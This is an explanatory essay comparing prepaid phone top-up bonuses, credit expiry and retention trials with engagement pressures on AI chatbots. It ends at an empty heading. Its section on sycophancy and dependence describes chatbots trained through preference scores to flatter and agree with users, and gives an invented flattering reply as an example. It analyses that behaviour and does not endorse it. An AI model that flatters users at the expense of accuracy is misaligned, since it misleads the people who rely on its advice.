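# Top-up rewards in prepaid telecom and engagement-driven design in AI chatbots

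## How prepaid phones and chatbots depend on returning customers

Customers pay for prepaid mobile service before they use it, whereas with contract (or "postpaid") service the operator bills them afterwards. AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are programs that answer messages in ordinary language, and companion chatbots play the role of a friend or partner. The two products have almost nothing in common technically, but they share a commercial problem in that many users can stop at any moment, without giving notice or cancelling anything.

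Prepaid phone operators have worked for decades to keep customers coming back, using bonus airtime, expiring credit and offers timed for customers who look ready to leave. Chatbot companies have faced the same pressure only recently. Some critics suspect that it pushes their products towards flattery, since a chatbot that praises people and agrees with them may bring them back more often, and may leave some of them dependent on it. This suspicion rests partly on an analogy with phone credit, which can suggest a cause but cannot establish it.

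### The prepaid account

A prepaid customer starts with a SIM, the chip or software that links a phone to a number and a network, and then adds money. This payment is called a top-up or recharge. The money either goes into a balance, from which the operator deducts the price of each call, text or megabyte, or buys a bundle, which is a fixed allowance of minutes and data. Credit and bundles usually expire after a set period, and the customer loses whatever is left.

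*Find out how to recharge a Pre-Paid service*, a help page from the Australian operator Telstra, says that an account enters a "recharge only period" when its recharge expires. The phone still receives calls, but data stops, and the customer can call only emergency services, free numbers and the recharge line. After six months of this, Telstra deactivates the service and the customer loses the number. A new recharge starts on the day of payment, so paying five days before expiry gives the customer two overlapping allowances for those five days rather than adding five days at the end. On some plans, unused data then rolls over.

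Other operators set different inactivity limits. *Pay-as-you-go mobile* (2023), a guide from the British regulator Ofcom, warns that some providers treat a number as inactive after as little as 70 days without a call, text or data, while others wait six months or longer. In India, rules that took effect in March 2013 bar operators from deactivating a prepaid number within the first 90 days of non-use, or while the account holds 20 rupees or more, according to a parliamentary answer in the Rajya Sabha (2013).

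Prepaid customers often value their phone number more than their credit. Stefano Porto Bonacci, an analyst at the consultancy Analysys Mason, describes a large group who keep a SIM active mainly to retain their number for WhatsApp, rely on Wi-Fi and top up as little as they can. In June 2025, Azerconnect Group in Azerbaijan targeted these customers with new rules (Porto Bonacci, 2025, *Mobile operators seeking to boost prepaid users' spend*). Credit alone no longer keeps a SIM active. Customers must buy a bundle or pay a minimum fee of 4 manats (about $2.30) that lasts 30 days, and they may lose the SIM after 90 days of doing neither. Those who pay for three months in a row earn a benefit. Azerconnect says the number of customers on its mid-tier bundles has since doubled, but it supplied this before-and-after count in an interview it had invited, so the figure is weak evidence that the new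 rules caused the rise.

### Winning each payment again

Prepaid customers have to keep topping up to remain customers, while contract customers keep paying unless they cancel. The American operator T-Mobile, for example, reported 2025 churn (the share of customers leaving) of 2.72% for prepaid and 0.93% for contract phones. These rates are probably monthly averages, since the full-year rates are close to the fourth-quarter ones and the industry usually reports churn by month. If so, and if all customers on each type of plan were equally likely to leave, about 28% of prepaid customers would leave within a year, compared with about 11% of contract customers.

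Leaving is easier still for someone who already owns a rival's SIM. *The Mobile Economy 2026*, from the operators' trade body GSMA, counts 8.8 billion wireless connections and 5.8 billion unique subscribers, or roughly three connections for every two subscribers, though some of the extra connections may be for devices other than phones. Older figures from GSMA's research arm differ. GSMA Intelligence's *Variable network quality a key driver of multi-SIM ownership* gives a worldwide average of 1.44 SIM cards per subscriber in 2016, down from a high of 1.50 in 2012, whereas its *Two thirds of Africans yet to join the mobile revolution*, from about 2012, gives 1.85.

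In the 2016 survey, the most common reason people gave for having more than one SIM was to keep work and private life apart, followed by uneven network quality. In Africa, according to the earlier article, the main reason was price, and people on tight budgets collected prepaid SIMs to get as many cheap deals as possible. Uganda's regulator found that a burst of promotions on calls within a single network had mostly attracted people buying a second SIM. An operator in such a market competes for each top-up with other operators whose SIMs may be in the same phone.

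Operators therefore reward customers for returning. *The Role of Peer Influence in Churn in Wireless Networks* (Han and Ferreira, 2014) cites earlier research which found that winning a new subscriber can be five times harder than keeping an existing one. Porto Bonacci describes loyalty programmes, including those of MTN Ghana and DITO in the Philippines, that give points for each top-up or extra minutes and data after a set number of top-ups. Rivals offer similar rewards, which limits what any operator gains from them. In South Africa, where bonus plans are common, MTN attributed a 0.7% fall in its prepaid base in 2025 to promotions and churn, MyBroadband reported.

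Before an operator can aim an offer at a customer who is leaving, it has to decide what leaving looks like. *A Survey on Churn Analysis* (2020) draws the line at the contract. Where there is one, its end marks the departure; where there is none, the company itself chooses how much inactivity counts. The choices vary a good deal:

- Han and Ferreira, working with a European operator's records from 2008 and 2009, used three months without placing a call.
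- *Increasing loyalty using predictive modeling in Business-to-Business Telecommunication* (2015) used two months without a refill.
- Mismar, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention*, used 180 days without a top-up, at an operator with tens of millions of prepaid subscribers.

Mismar and colleagues built their model to identify, three months before the 180 days ran out, which customers were likely to leave, so that the operator could make a retention offer in time. They also found that the operator's most valuable customers tended to spend less over time rather than leave outright, which a yes-or-no measure of churn misses.

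### How chatbot companies count return

App companies borrowed the same approach but use shorter periods. *Early Churn Prediction from Large Scale User-Product Interaction Time Series* (2023), a study of a fantasy sports platform, treats one week of inactivity as churn. A chatbot company typically counts daily, weekly and monthly active users, the people who used the product at least once in that period. It can also record the length of a session, the number of messages in it, and retention, the share of new users who are still active after, say, 30 days. Engagement is the general term for these measures. The phone industry's headline customer count is similar to monthly active users. Airtel Africa's *Three Months Results for Period Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) defines a customer as someone who has used any of the company's services in the last 30 days.

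People who use a chatbot for free are most like prepaid phone customers. They have no contract, they can keep two or three chatbots on one phone, and the company learns they have left only when they don't come back. Subscribers whose plans renew automatically are more like contract customers, because they keep paying if they forget to cancel, and the company tracks renewals.

A chatbot company can depend on returning customers without gaining from longer conversations. A subscriber on a flat monthly price who sends twice as many messages pays the same but costs more to serve. Long conversations benefit the company if they predict renewal, or if the company sells advertising or charges by use.

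### How a chatbot learns what people prefer

A bonus does not change the calls a phone network carries, but a company can shape a chatbot's answers by training it to improve almost any measure of success.

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. In preference training, the model then writes two answers to the same message, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts which ones people would pick. Then they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with.

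A common version of the arithmetic is short. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers A at

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises that chance to about 88%. The formula has no term for truth, which affects the scores only as far as raters notice it and care about it. If raters pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the reward model will learn to score the flattering answer about 0.2 points higher. That lead is small, but it is present in every such comparison, and training pushes the chatbot towards whatever reliably scores higher.

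A company can get these choices from paid raters, from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its app, or from a record of whether people kept talking after a given answer. Whichever it uses is the training signal, the measure that the model learns to increase.

### Sycophancy and dependence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she has written to her sister to say she will miss the wedding because she has been seated next to a cousin she dislikes. She asks whether she was right. A helpful answer might be, "I can see why that stung. But a missed wedding is hard to undo, and your sister may not know how bad things are with your cousin. Could you ask her to move you?" A flattering answer might be, "Absolutely. You set a boundary, and that takes courage. Someone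 who valued you would have thought about the seating." Both answers are kind in tone, and the woman may well prefer the flattering one that evening. But it judges her sister, about whom the chatbot knows almost nothing, and gives the woman no new option.

Researchers do not all count the same behavior as sycophancy. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), a review of three studies for Tech Policy Press, describes a test by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy in 58% of interactions with three chatbots, all since superseded. That figure includes both "progressive" sycophancy, where the chatbot gives way to a user who is right, and "regressive" sycophancy, where it gives way to a user who is wrong. Only the regressive kind fits the definition above, so the 58% overstates the problem by that definition.

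Dependence is reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other people or the user's own judgment. Heavy use alone does not establish dependence. A programmer who consults a chatbot all day may be less dependent on it than someone who sends three messages a night instead of calling a friend. Iyer writes that affirming chatbots can foster dependence. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues that the review covers, participants rated flattering answers as better and more trustworthy and were less willing to make up after a quarrel. These results are worrying, but high trust ratings do not establish dependence, and researchers who report "dependence" need to state what they measured.

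### Price, app and model

A company that wants people back can act on three things.

A company that wants customers to return can change the price or the allowance, such as by offering bonus data with a top-up, a free month or a higher message limit for subscribers. These access incentives leave the service itself unchanged. The company can also change the design of the app by adding notifications, daily streaks or a prompt to stay when people try to leave. A chatbot company can also change the model by including some measure of return or approval in the training signal, which changes the answers themselves.

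A top-up bonus acts on the price and on nothing else. It may well change the customer, who pays sooner or more often to collect it, but the call sounds the same. Operators do train models on their customers' behaviour, as Mismar and colleagues did, but the output of such a model is a list of people to send offers to. Nobody holds a conversation with it. The claim about chatbots is that pressure for return reaches the model, and for that to be true four things have to hold:

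1. Chatbot companies want users to return.
2. Flattery makes users return more than they otherwise would.
3. Companies measure that rise and reward it, either by training on it or by keeping whichever version of a model produced it.
4. Models become more flattering as a result.

Prepaid phones support the first of these claims by analogy, but offer hardly any support for the rest. The second could easily be false, since people may enjoy flattery and still drop a chatbot whose advice turns out badly. The third can be true without anyone intending to build a flattering chatbot. If flattery brings users back, a team that runs an A/B test (a randomised comparison of two versions on real users) and keeps the version with more weekly users will select for flattery without knowing it. Frequent use does not establish dependence, because people can return often to something they could happily do without.

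Another possible explanation for sycophancy is that raters like agreement. If they do, ordinary preference training will produce some sycophancy even at a laboratory that has no interest in whether users return. A flattering model is therefore not in itself evidence that the need for returning users caused the flattery. The same is true of an episode such as OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, unless one also knows what the company put into the training signal and how it chose which version to release.

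## Recharge bonuses and expiring airtime in South Africa

Prepaid offers in South Africa change often. In its half-yearly price report, the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA, 2026) counted 119 new promotions from phone and internet companies in the second half of 2025. Four schemes show how the main designs work: MTN Zone, MTN's Bonus Bonanza, Cell C's Mega Bonus and Vodacom's Just 4 You.

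### Discounts by place and time

MTN Zone set the price of a call by how busy the network was at that time and place. Bizcommunity reported that at launch the full price was R2.50 a minute and discounts went as high as 95%, which would bring the price down to 12.5 cents a minute. Customers dialled a code to join the plan and switched on a setting that let nearby masts send short messages to their phones. The screen then showed the current discount, which changed as they moved around. The discount stayed fixed during a call, even if the hour changed or the customer travelled into another mast's area. At first the discounts covered only calls to other MTN customers.

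By February 2013 the vast majority of MTN's prepaid customers used Zone, according to TechCentral. MTN put the average price at 88 cents a minute, down from R1.80 four years earlier and below the flat 99 cents that its rival Cell C charged. It also claimed that nearly a third of Zone traffic was free and that only about 2% of Zone customers left each month. These are MTN's own numbers, released during a price war. Prices varied widely around the average, and someone who had to call from a crowded place at a busy hour could pay close to the full R2.50. There was no comparison group for the 2% figure, so it isn't evidence that Zone kept anyone from leaving.

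Critics complained that customers could not understand the plan. MTN's managing director, Karel Pienaar, told TechCentral in 2012 that customers knew their discount and could save less urgent calls for when rates were cheaper. MTN's results for the first half of that year fit his account reasonably well. Paid minutes rose 15.6% while airtime and subscription revenue rose 5.9%, so MTN seems to have sold more calls at a lower average price.

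MTN has probably discontinued Zone. In October 2025 it listed six prepaid plans whose customers could buy certain special bundles, and Zone was not among them.

### Bonus airtime

Bonus Bonanza was on that list. TechCentral reported that MTN launched the plan in December 2022 as the default for new customers and promised "double bonus airtime" on every recharge of R5 or more. In MTN's example, a customer who pays R25 gets another R25 as a bonus, which expires after 24 hours.

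A rand of bonus airtime buys less than a rand of paid airtime. Calls cost 99 cents a minute from paid airtime and R2.50 from the bonus, so the R25 payment buys about 25 minutes and the R25 bonus buys 10. The bonus doubles the balance but increases talk time by only 40%. For data the gain is only 25%, because a megabyte costs 25 cents from paid airtime and R1 from the bonus.

MTN's previous default plans also charged 99 cents a minute, according to ICASA's report on late 2019. A customer who ignored the bonus therefore paid no more for calls than before, so it would be unfair to call the offer a trick that leaves customers worse off.

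Other operators have used the same technique. Vodacom's *Khosi Bonus Price Plans* give a bonus equal to any recharge of R12 or more, but calls cost R3.00 a minute from the bonus and R1.65 from paid airtime. The last column below shows the extra talk time for a customer who uses the whole bonus.

| Plan | Advertised bonus | Paid airtime, per minute | Bonus airtime, per minute | Extra talk time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
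| Cell C Mega Bonus, 2016 | 200% | R1.50 | R1.50 | 200% |
| Cell C Mega Bonus, undated terms | 100% | R1.52 | R2.50 | 61% |
| MTN Bonus Bonanza, 2022 | 100% | R0.99 | R2.50 | 40% |
| Vodacom Khosi Bonus, undated terms | 100% | R1.65 | R3.00 | 55% |

### Was the Mega Bonus cheaper?

The 2016 version of Mega Bonus was by far the most generous of these. Research ICT Africa's *Top operators for personalised prepaid products* (2016) ranked it the cheapest way in South Africa to buy a modest monthly basket of calls and texts. A customer who recharged with R5 (then about 35 US cents) got an extra R10, for a total of R15 of airtime valid for three days. Ten such recharges covered a month, so R50 bought R150 of airtime. However, calls cost R1.50 a minute, compared with R0.66 on Cell C's cheapest flat-rate plan.

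If the customer uses everything, Mega Bonus wins easily:

- R150 of airtime at R1.50 a minute buys 100 minutes, at an effective 50 cents each.
- R50 of airtime at 66 cents a minute buys about 76 minutes.

The comparison with the flat plan changes if some of the bonus expires. When Cell C extended the scheme in 2014, the three-day limit applied to the free airtime, according to ITWeb's *Cell C boosts MegaBonus value* (2014). If that was still true in 2016 and the paid R50 kept its value, a customer had to use at least 64% of her bonus airtime before it expired to match the flat plan's 76 minutes. The R50 bought 33 minutes at R1.50 a minute, so about 42 more had to come from the bonus, which held 67.

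The general rule, for a plan that charges the same rate for paid and bonus airtime, is that the customer comes out ahead when the share of the bonus she uses is greater than

(payment ÷ bonus) × (bonus plan's rate ÷ flat rate − 1).

Here that is 0.5 × (1.50 ÷ 0.66 − 1), or 0.64. If the paid airtime also expired after three days, she would have to use 76% of the whole R15 each time.

So the scheme suited people who talked a lot, although light callers saw the same advertised offer. Someone who made 100 minutes of calls a month, spread evenly, would pay R50 on Mega Bonus and R66 on the flat plan. Someone who made 20 minutes of calls a month would use only 2 bonus minutes before each bonus expired, then use paid airtime at R1.50 a minute. They would recharge about every eight days and pay about R19 a month, compared with R13 on the flat plan.

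In 2014 the free airtime also worked only for calls and texts to other Cell C customers, and Cell C was smaller than Vodacom or MTN. If that still applied in 2016, the 42 minutes of calls had to be to people on the same network.

Later customers probably got a worse deal. Cell C's undated *MegaBonus Terms and Conditions* sets the bonus at 100% and charges R2.50 a minute for calls made with it. On those terms, R50 of recharges buys at most 53 minutes, so each minute costs at least about 94 cents, more than a flat rate of 66 cents.

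In the same document, Cell C states that if a customer recharges before her bonus expires, it adds the old bonus to the new one and extends the expiry date for both. Of the rules in the document, this is the most likely to bring her back. A customer with R4 of bonus left on the third day can keep it by recharging with another R5, but she loses it if she waits until the fourth day. Someone who recharges every three days never loses any bonus and can carry it over from a quiet week to a busy one, but only for as long as she keeps paying.

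By the time of those terms, Cell C was putting new customers on a different plan, UltraBonus, and they had to switch to get Mega Bonus. UltraBonus airtime lasts 24 hours, according to Cell C's *Ultrabonus Terms and Conditions*. In August 2025 the company was selling starter packs for another plan, Supa Bonus, according to the rules of a smartphone promotion (Cell C, 2025). Under the *Supa Bonus Prepaid Plan Terms and Conditions* (Cell C, 2024), calls cost R2.50 a minute with either paid or bonus airtime. Bonus airtime is therefore no longer worth less per rand than paid airtime, but only because paid calls have become so expensive.

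### Offers made to one customer

Vodacom's Just 4 You had no common price list. Customers opened a menu on their phones and found bundles of data, minutes or both, which Vodacom had chosen for them individually and could change at any time. Research ICT Africa found 1GB advertised under the scheme for R79 in 2016, when Vodacom's ordinary price was R149. It left the offer out of its main price comparison because the validity period varied between customers.

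Vodacom was still adding Just 4 You bundles in October 2019. It is unclear whether it still uses the name, but personalised pricing continues. In September 2025 MTN introduced personalised bundles with discounts of 0% to 70%, depending on how much the customer usually spends. Its 30-day 2GB bundle, which has a standard price of R49, could cost a customer as little as R14.70. ICASA could not find these bundles on MTN's website. Another MTN scheme, MyTown, targets offers by location, with notified prices of R49, R59 and R69 for the same seven-day 5GB bundle.

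A personalised discount can save a customer real money, but it also makes it very hard for her to tell whether her price is good, since her neighbour's may differ and her own may change tomorrow. She may also learn to wait for a better one. An operator that gives its largest discounts to people who have cut their spending is in effect rewarding them for spending less.

Cell C tried a less predictable reward in 2019. Customers who bought a WhatsApp bundle had a chance of receiving between 1 and 5,400 free minutes, at times the company chose. ICASA described this as a tactic to increase sales. Prize draws work similarly. Between May and June 2026, anyone who bought at least R10 of MTN airtime or data at certain shops could enter a draw for R10,000 in shopping vouchers, according to Flash's *MTN national Campaign* (2026).

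### Small payments and airtime loans

All of these schemes depend on payments small enough to make often. In 2016, MTN's Data-on-the-Go bundle cost R5 for 35MB, valid for 24 hours. Someone who bought it every day for a month spent R150 and got about 1GB, but could never use more than 35MB in a day. MTN also sold 1GB for R160, with a temporary bonus of 500MB. The daily buyer spent R10 less but got about a third less data, and presumably bought daily because she couldn't spare R160 at once.

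Some offers reward a larger payment on a particular day. Pressportal's *MTN SA Offers 1GB Free Data With R50 Daily Recharge* (2026) describes a World Cup promotion that gave customers 1GB of data for a television streaming service if they recharged with R50 or more in a day. They had to claim the data by midnight and use it within 24 hours.

Operators also lend airtime to customers who have run out. The customer repays the loan, usually with a fee, from her next top-up. Vodacom notified ICASA of an "Airtime and Data Advance" in the second half of 2025, and Cell C calls its version Emergency Airtime. Cell C gives no bonus on borrowed airtime. Under the undated Mega Bonus terms, a customer who paid R5 got R10 of airtime, while one who borrowed R5 got only R5. A debt of a few rand can't do much to stop a customer who has another prepaid SIM from switching to it.

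When a customer on Vodacom's *Power Bonus* plan uses up her data, Vodacom by default takes R3.50 from her airtime for a 20MB bundle that lasts three days. A new customer on the plan also can't receive calls or texts, other than Vodacom's own, until she has recharged with at least R10. That condition has little in common with a bonus, since it withholds part of the ordinary service.

### The case for expiry and the case against

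The best argument for these designs is that they let people with very little money use a phone. A customer with R5 can make calls today. Short validity periods can also make lower prices possible. In late 2025, Vodacom charged R95 for 1.5GB valid for 30 days and R20 for the same amount valid for one day. Someone who needs all that data in a single afternoon saves R75.

Unused capacity also supports the argument, because a network can't save it and sell it later. A nearly free call through a quiet mast costs the operator little and may be worth a good deal to the caller. This justifies Zone's discounts better than it justifies an expiring bonus, because Zone charged less when and where the network was quiet, while a 24-hour limit on bonus airtime pushes customers to use it soon, however busy the network is.

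Expiry is not technically necessary either. Old Mutual Connect, a small operator that uses another company's network, sells 1GB for R45, and most of its data bundles never expire. MTN charges R89 for 1.2GB that lasts 30 days. Telkom, which has its own network, gives customers more than six months to use even a R7.50 bundle. The comparison casts doubt on the need for a 30-day limit, but it doesn't prove that every operator could drop expiry without raising prices, because these companies may differ in coverage or costs.

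Small bundles usually cost more per megabyte. ICASA's acting chairperson complained about this to a parliamentary committee in 2017, according to SAnews' *ICASA attends to "crazy" out of bundle data prices* (2017). He was harsher about out-of-bundle prices, which could jump from an average of 5 cents a megabyte to R2 once a bundle ran out. Under the 2019 Just 4 You prices, 75MB cost R25 and 1GB cost R115, both for 30 days, so the smaller bundle was about three times as expensive per megabyte.

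Heavy users can save a lot under these schemes, while light users may pay more than they would on a plain tariff. Published prices aren't enough to determine who gains overall or whether a bonus makes people top up more often. The operators know how much credit expires unused, and that figure would help considerably with the first question. The second requires an experiment.

### Rules on expiry and promotions

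Nigeria's regulator banned telecom promotions and lotteries in 2012, after customer complaints and during a period of poor service, but operators later resumed them. South Africa has let promotions continue as long as operators notify ICASA seven days before launch, and its regulation has focused on expiry.

Since 2018, South African operators have let customers roll over unused data into a new validity period, but the operators set the conditions. Some required customers to buy a new bundle to keep the old one (Mawson, 2026, *ICASA moves to curb data expiry 'exploitation'*). Others charged for rollover. In 2019, a Cell C customer could pay R2 to keep 100MB for one more day.

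ICASA put off stricter rules in 2023, when it updated only its service-quality standards because, its committee chairperson said, those were "far less controversial". It finally published ICASA's *End-User and Subscriber Service Charter Amendment Regulations, 2025* (2026) on 23 January 2026, and they are due to take effect a year later. The main requirements are these:

- Operators must roll over unused data, minutes and texts at least once, automatically and free, if the bundle lasts more than seven days and the SIM is still active, according to Fast Company's *The end of lost mobile data* (2026). They must also let customers transfer unused bundles to others on the same network.
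- They must use up a customer's oldest bundle first, and may charge out-of-bundle prices only if she has agreed to them, Business Report explains.
- They must notify customers as a bundle runs down. The news aggregator Particle.news gives the thresholds as 50%, 80% and 100% of the bundle.

In Parliament of South Africa's *ICASA regulation amendments decisive step forward* (2026), Khusela Sangoni-Diko, who chairs the parliamentary committee on communications, welcomed the rules as protection for prepaid users who lose bundles they have paid for. But because of the seven-day cut-off, customers who buy data a day or a week at a time will get no rollover. Free and promotional offers are also exempt, according to Particle.news. The Mega Bonus and Bonus Bonanza airtime would therefore be exempt on both grounds, because it is free and lasts five days at most.

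An earlier reform also did less for poorer customers. South Africa cut the fees that operators charge each other for connecting calls by 90% between 2009 and 2017. *The impact of heterogenous consumer preferences on welfare outcomes of government interventions* (Hawthorne, 2019) estimated that this explained about 60% of the fall in contract prices, after adjusting for quality, but only 30% of the fall in prepaid prices. The new rules could also help poorer customers less if richer customers buy most of the 30-day bundles.

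In July, TechCentral's *MTN, Vodacom take Icasa to court over data expiry rules* (2026) reported that MTN and Vodacom want the high court to set the regulations aside. They argue that parts of the rules are unclear, according to Patel's *EFF blasts Vodacom and MTN over court bid to block data rollover* (2026). Mzekandaba's *ICASA rules to close data expiry loopholes* (2026) reported that ICASA defended the rules in Parliament in August, while the case was pending.

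Cell C introduced automatic rollover for its customers in November 2026, two months before the deadline (Gibson, 2026, *Cell C customers get automatic data rollover*).

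## Randomised tests of offers to prepaid customers

An operator can use a randomised trial to test whether an offer brings people back. The operator picks a group of customers, chooses at random who gets the offer, and later compares everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't. Checking whether the customers who accepted the offer stayed longer isn't enough, because people who plan to stay have more reason to accept.

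Marketing researchers have published several randomised trials with phone companies, two on ordinary prepaid accounts and three on services that customers paid for in other ways. The prepaid trials suggest that a well-timed offer can keep a customer who is about to lapse, but that most offers add little or nothing to what people spend.

### Free credit before suspension

*Beyond the Target Customer* (Ascarza, Ebbes and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial at the second-largest mobile operator in Australia, which had about 10 million customers. Participants had a prepaid plan that lasted 28 days from each top-up. During that time, calls within the network were unlimited, and customers used their credit for other calls and for data. The operator suspended the account if the credit ran out or 28 days passed without a top-up. Much as at Telstra, the phone could then only receive calls and texts,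 and the operator closed the account after six months without a top-up.

The researchers selected 1,041 customers who faced suspension within a week unless they topped up. All of them had at least one contact on the same network. A randomly chosen 63% received a text message offering free credit if they replied "Yes", and the rest received nothing. Customers had seven days to accept the offer, and the credit expired seven days after they accepted.

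The researchers also followed these customers' contacts, meaning anyone on the network who had exchanged at least two calls or texts with them in the previous month. A few contacts had received a promotion themselves or knew somebody else who had, which could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers dropped every targeted customer with such a contact. That left 961 targeted customers and 4,700 contacts, whose activity they tracked for four weeks before the offer and 12 weeks after it.

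| Outcome | Free credit offered | No offer |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted customers suspended in week 1 | 35.4% | 47.6% |
| Targeted customers suspended in week 12 | 48.4% | 57.8% |
| Change in targeted customers' outgoing minutes per week | −6.6 | −13.2 |
| Contacts suspended in week 12 | 27.6% | 30.7% |
| Contacts who had left by week 12 | 2.4% | 3.7% |

In the first week, the offer prevented suspension for about one in eight customers who received it. By week 12, the gap in suspension rates between customers who received the offer and those who did not had narrowed only a little, to 9.4 percentage points. With groups of this size, the true gap in week 12 could plausibly be anything from about 3 to 16 points, so the effect is very probably real.

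Ascarza and colleagues also report that the offer raised the targeted customers' calling by 35% compared with customers who got no offer. Calling fell in both groups, as one would expect of people about to lapse at an operator whose traffic was falling generally, but it fell less among those who got the offer. The 35% comes from a model of proportional changes, in which a doubling of calling counts equally for light and heavy users. The gap between the groups was 6.5 minutes a week, or about 19% of the 35 minutes that these customers averaged beforehand.

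### Why the effect outlasted the credit

The free credit was gone by the end of the second week, but the gap in calling between the two groups then widened. This suggests that the credit was not the whole reason for the extra calling. In the model's estimates, calling was roughly 26% higher in the first six weeks and 40% higher in the last six.

The 28-day limit also makes the suspension figures more informative. A customer who was still active in week 12 must have topped up in the previous four weeks, at least six weeks after the free credit expired. Some customers therefore kept paying when they would otherwise have stopped.

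This matters because a reward that works only while it lasts is just a temporary price cut. If people behave differently after the reward has gone, something about them or their circumstances has changed. There are at least three candidates for what changed here:

- Habit. Customers may have got back into the routine of calling and topping up.
- A more active network. Their extra calls may have led other people to call them more, which made the SIM more useful.
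- Avoiding suspension. About 70% of the targeted customers were suspended at some point in the 12 weeks, and only about a third of those became active again. The offer may simply have carried some people past a point from which most don't return, at least within three months.

The contacts' call records provide some evidence for the network explanation. The targeted customers' contacts received nothing from the operator, yet they made 9.7% more minutes of calls than the contacts of customers who got no offer. Most of the extra minutes were in calls to other people. When the researchers left out calls to the targeted customer, the gap in weeks 7 to 12 fell only from 7.6 to 7.3 minutes a week. The rise was 14.3% among contacts with strong ties to the targeted customer and 5.3% among those with weak ties. It was smaller among contacts who had many other people to call on the network.

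Gossip about the promotion is a less likely explanation, because contacts who heard about it would also have learned that the operator had left them out.

To test this route more directly, Ascarza and colleagues used the random offer to isolate the extra calls and texts to contacts that it had caused. They found that these led the contacts to use the service more and leave it less often later on. The method assumes that the offer affected contacts only through those calls and texts, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from calling records.

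The effect on contacts is less certain than the effect on suspension. In the later weeks, the gap among contacts was 7.6 minutes, larger than the 6.5-minute gap among the customers who received the offer. That is odd for an indirect effect, even though contacts called about twice as much at the start. The difference in departures is a few dozen people. The analysis of departures also treated each contact as a separate case, although a single random draw assigned all of a customer's contacts together, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

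For the targeted customers, the trial can rule out the credit as the full explanation, but it can't distinguish between habit, a more active network and avoiding suspension. All three predict that someone who accepts free credit in week 1 will be calling more in week 10. An offer of free data might help to separate them, since customers can watch videos without having contacts on the same network.

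The operator probably profited from the spillover, by an estimated $0.85 per contact over the 12 weeks, or about $4.25 for each targeted customer. The researchers used average margins for this estimate because they had no figures for individuals.

### 140 campaigns at one operator

The Australian trial tested a single offer, which worked. A much larger study, *Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026), gives a better idea of how offers usually perform. It analysed 96 weeks of text-message offers from an operator in the Middle East, covering 140 campaigns and 584,141 prepaid customers.

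The campaigns had different purposes, such as reactivating dormant customers or selling an additional product. In most, the customer had to recharge or buy data, and the rewards included data, credit and bonuses. Each week the operator identified which customers qualified for a campaign and sent the offer to a random 79% of them on average. The typical customer went through about 28 of these weekly draws, getting the offer in some and not in others.

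The researchers measured each draw's outcome as the amount of money the customer recharged in the 30 days after it minus the amount she recharged in the 30 days before.

Most campaigns made no clear difference to customers' spending. The estimated effects ranged from about −$2.80 to a little over $3 per customer, compared with average recharges of about $88 in 30 days. In a joint model of all 140 campaigns, 14 clearly raised spending and 10 clearly lowered it. When the researchers analysed each campaign separately, only 2.5% showed a clear rise and 2.5% a clear fall, which is what chance alone would produce.

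An offer can lower spending because free credit replaces credit that the customer would have bought. Consistent with this, offers raised spending among people who had hardly used their phones in the previous month and reduced it among the heaviest users, who had typically used 381 minutes. Campaigns aimed at dormant customers also did better than the other campaigns did on average. The Australian result agrees with this pattern, since the people in that trial were about to lapse and used their phones far less than their contacts did.

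### Customer, campaign and week

Having so many draws for each person allowed Ebbes and colleagues to ask why offers work better on some occasions than on others. Their model treats the effect of an offer as a sum:

effect = overall average + week + campaign + customer

The week term covers anything that made all offers more or less effective at that time, such as a holiday. The campaign term covers the design of the offer. The customer term has two parts. One depends on the customer's recent use and the offers she has already had, both of which the operator can see. The other is a fixed number for each customer, estimated from the difference in her spending between the times she got an offer and the times she didn't.

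In an invented example, suppose the overall average is zero, the campaign adds $0.50, a poor week subtracts $0.30 and the customer's light use adds $2. If her response to offers also tends to be $3 larger than that of other light users, the model predicts that this offer will raise her recharges by $5.20.

In the real data, fixed differences between customers accounted for 61% of the variation in the effect, measured as a share of the summed standard deviations of the parts. Recent use and past offers accounted for another 30%, the campaign for 6% and the week for 4%. The effect therefore varied far more with the customer than with the offer.

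The 61% may be too high. Twenty-eight draws are few for judging one person's response to offers, and the researchers acknowledge that the uncertainty may inflate this share. The model could identify only about 14% of customers as clearly more responsive than their use and history would suggest. The 6% for campaigns may also be specific to this operator, which sent all its offers by text message. The design of a bonus may matter more in a market like South Africa's, where one plan's bonus can add 40% to a customer's talk time and another's 200%.

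### Offer fatigue

The same study found that customers respond less to each offer when they have had many recently. To measure this, Ebbes and colleagues gave each customer a running count of past offers in which older ones matter less. An offer loses a quarter of its weight every week, so that

count = the sum of 0.75ᵏ over all past offers, where k is the number of weeks since each offer.

A customer who received offers one, two and three weeks ago has a count of 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42, or 1.73. If the operator then sends her no offers for eight weeks, her count falls to 0.17. If it instead sends her an offer every week, her count climbs towards 3. The researchers chose 0.75 themselves, so it is not a finding about how quickly an offer's effect fades.

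They sorted customers into five groups, with average counts from about 1.4 to 2.8. The higher the count, the less a further offer increased spending. They also looked at the time since a customer's last offer, and found that her response took more than eight weeks to get close to its original level.

This is good evidence that frequent offers go together with weaker responses, but it is less certain that the frequency causes them. The operator randomised who got an offer each week, but not how often people qualified. A customer who keeps lapsing will qualify for many offers aimed at lapsed customers, and may respond poorly for other reasons. The model partly addresses this by adjusting for recent use and for fixed differences between customers.

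The timing of the measurements may also exaggerate fatigue. Each outcome covers 30 days, but the operator made new draws every week. A customer who missed an offer one week could easily get one the next, so the test often compares an offer now with an offer slightly later. This would make offers look less effective than they are, especially for customers who qualify most often.

The study also doesn't explain why people stop responding. They may ignore constant messages, have learned to wait for a better deal, or already have enough credit from the last offer. Whatever the reason, an operator probably couldn't raise these customers' spending for long just by sending more offers.

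### Choosing who gets an offer

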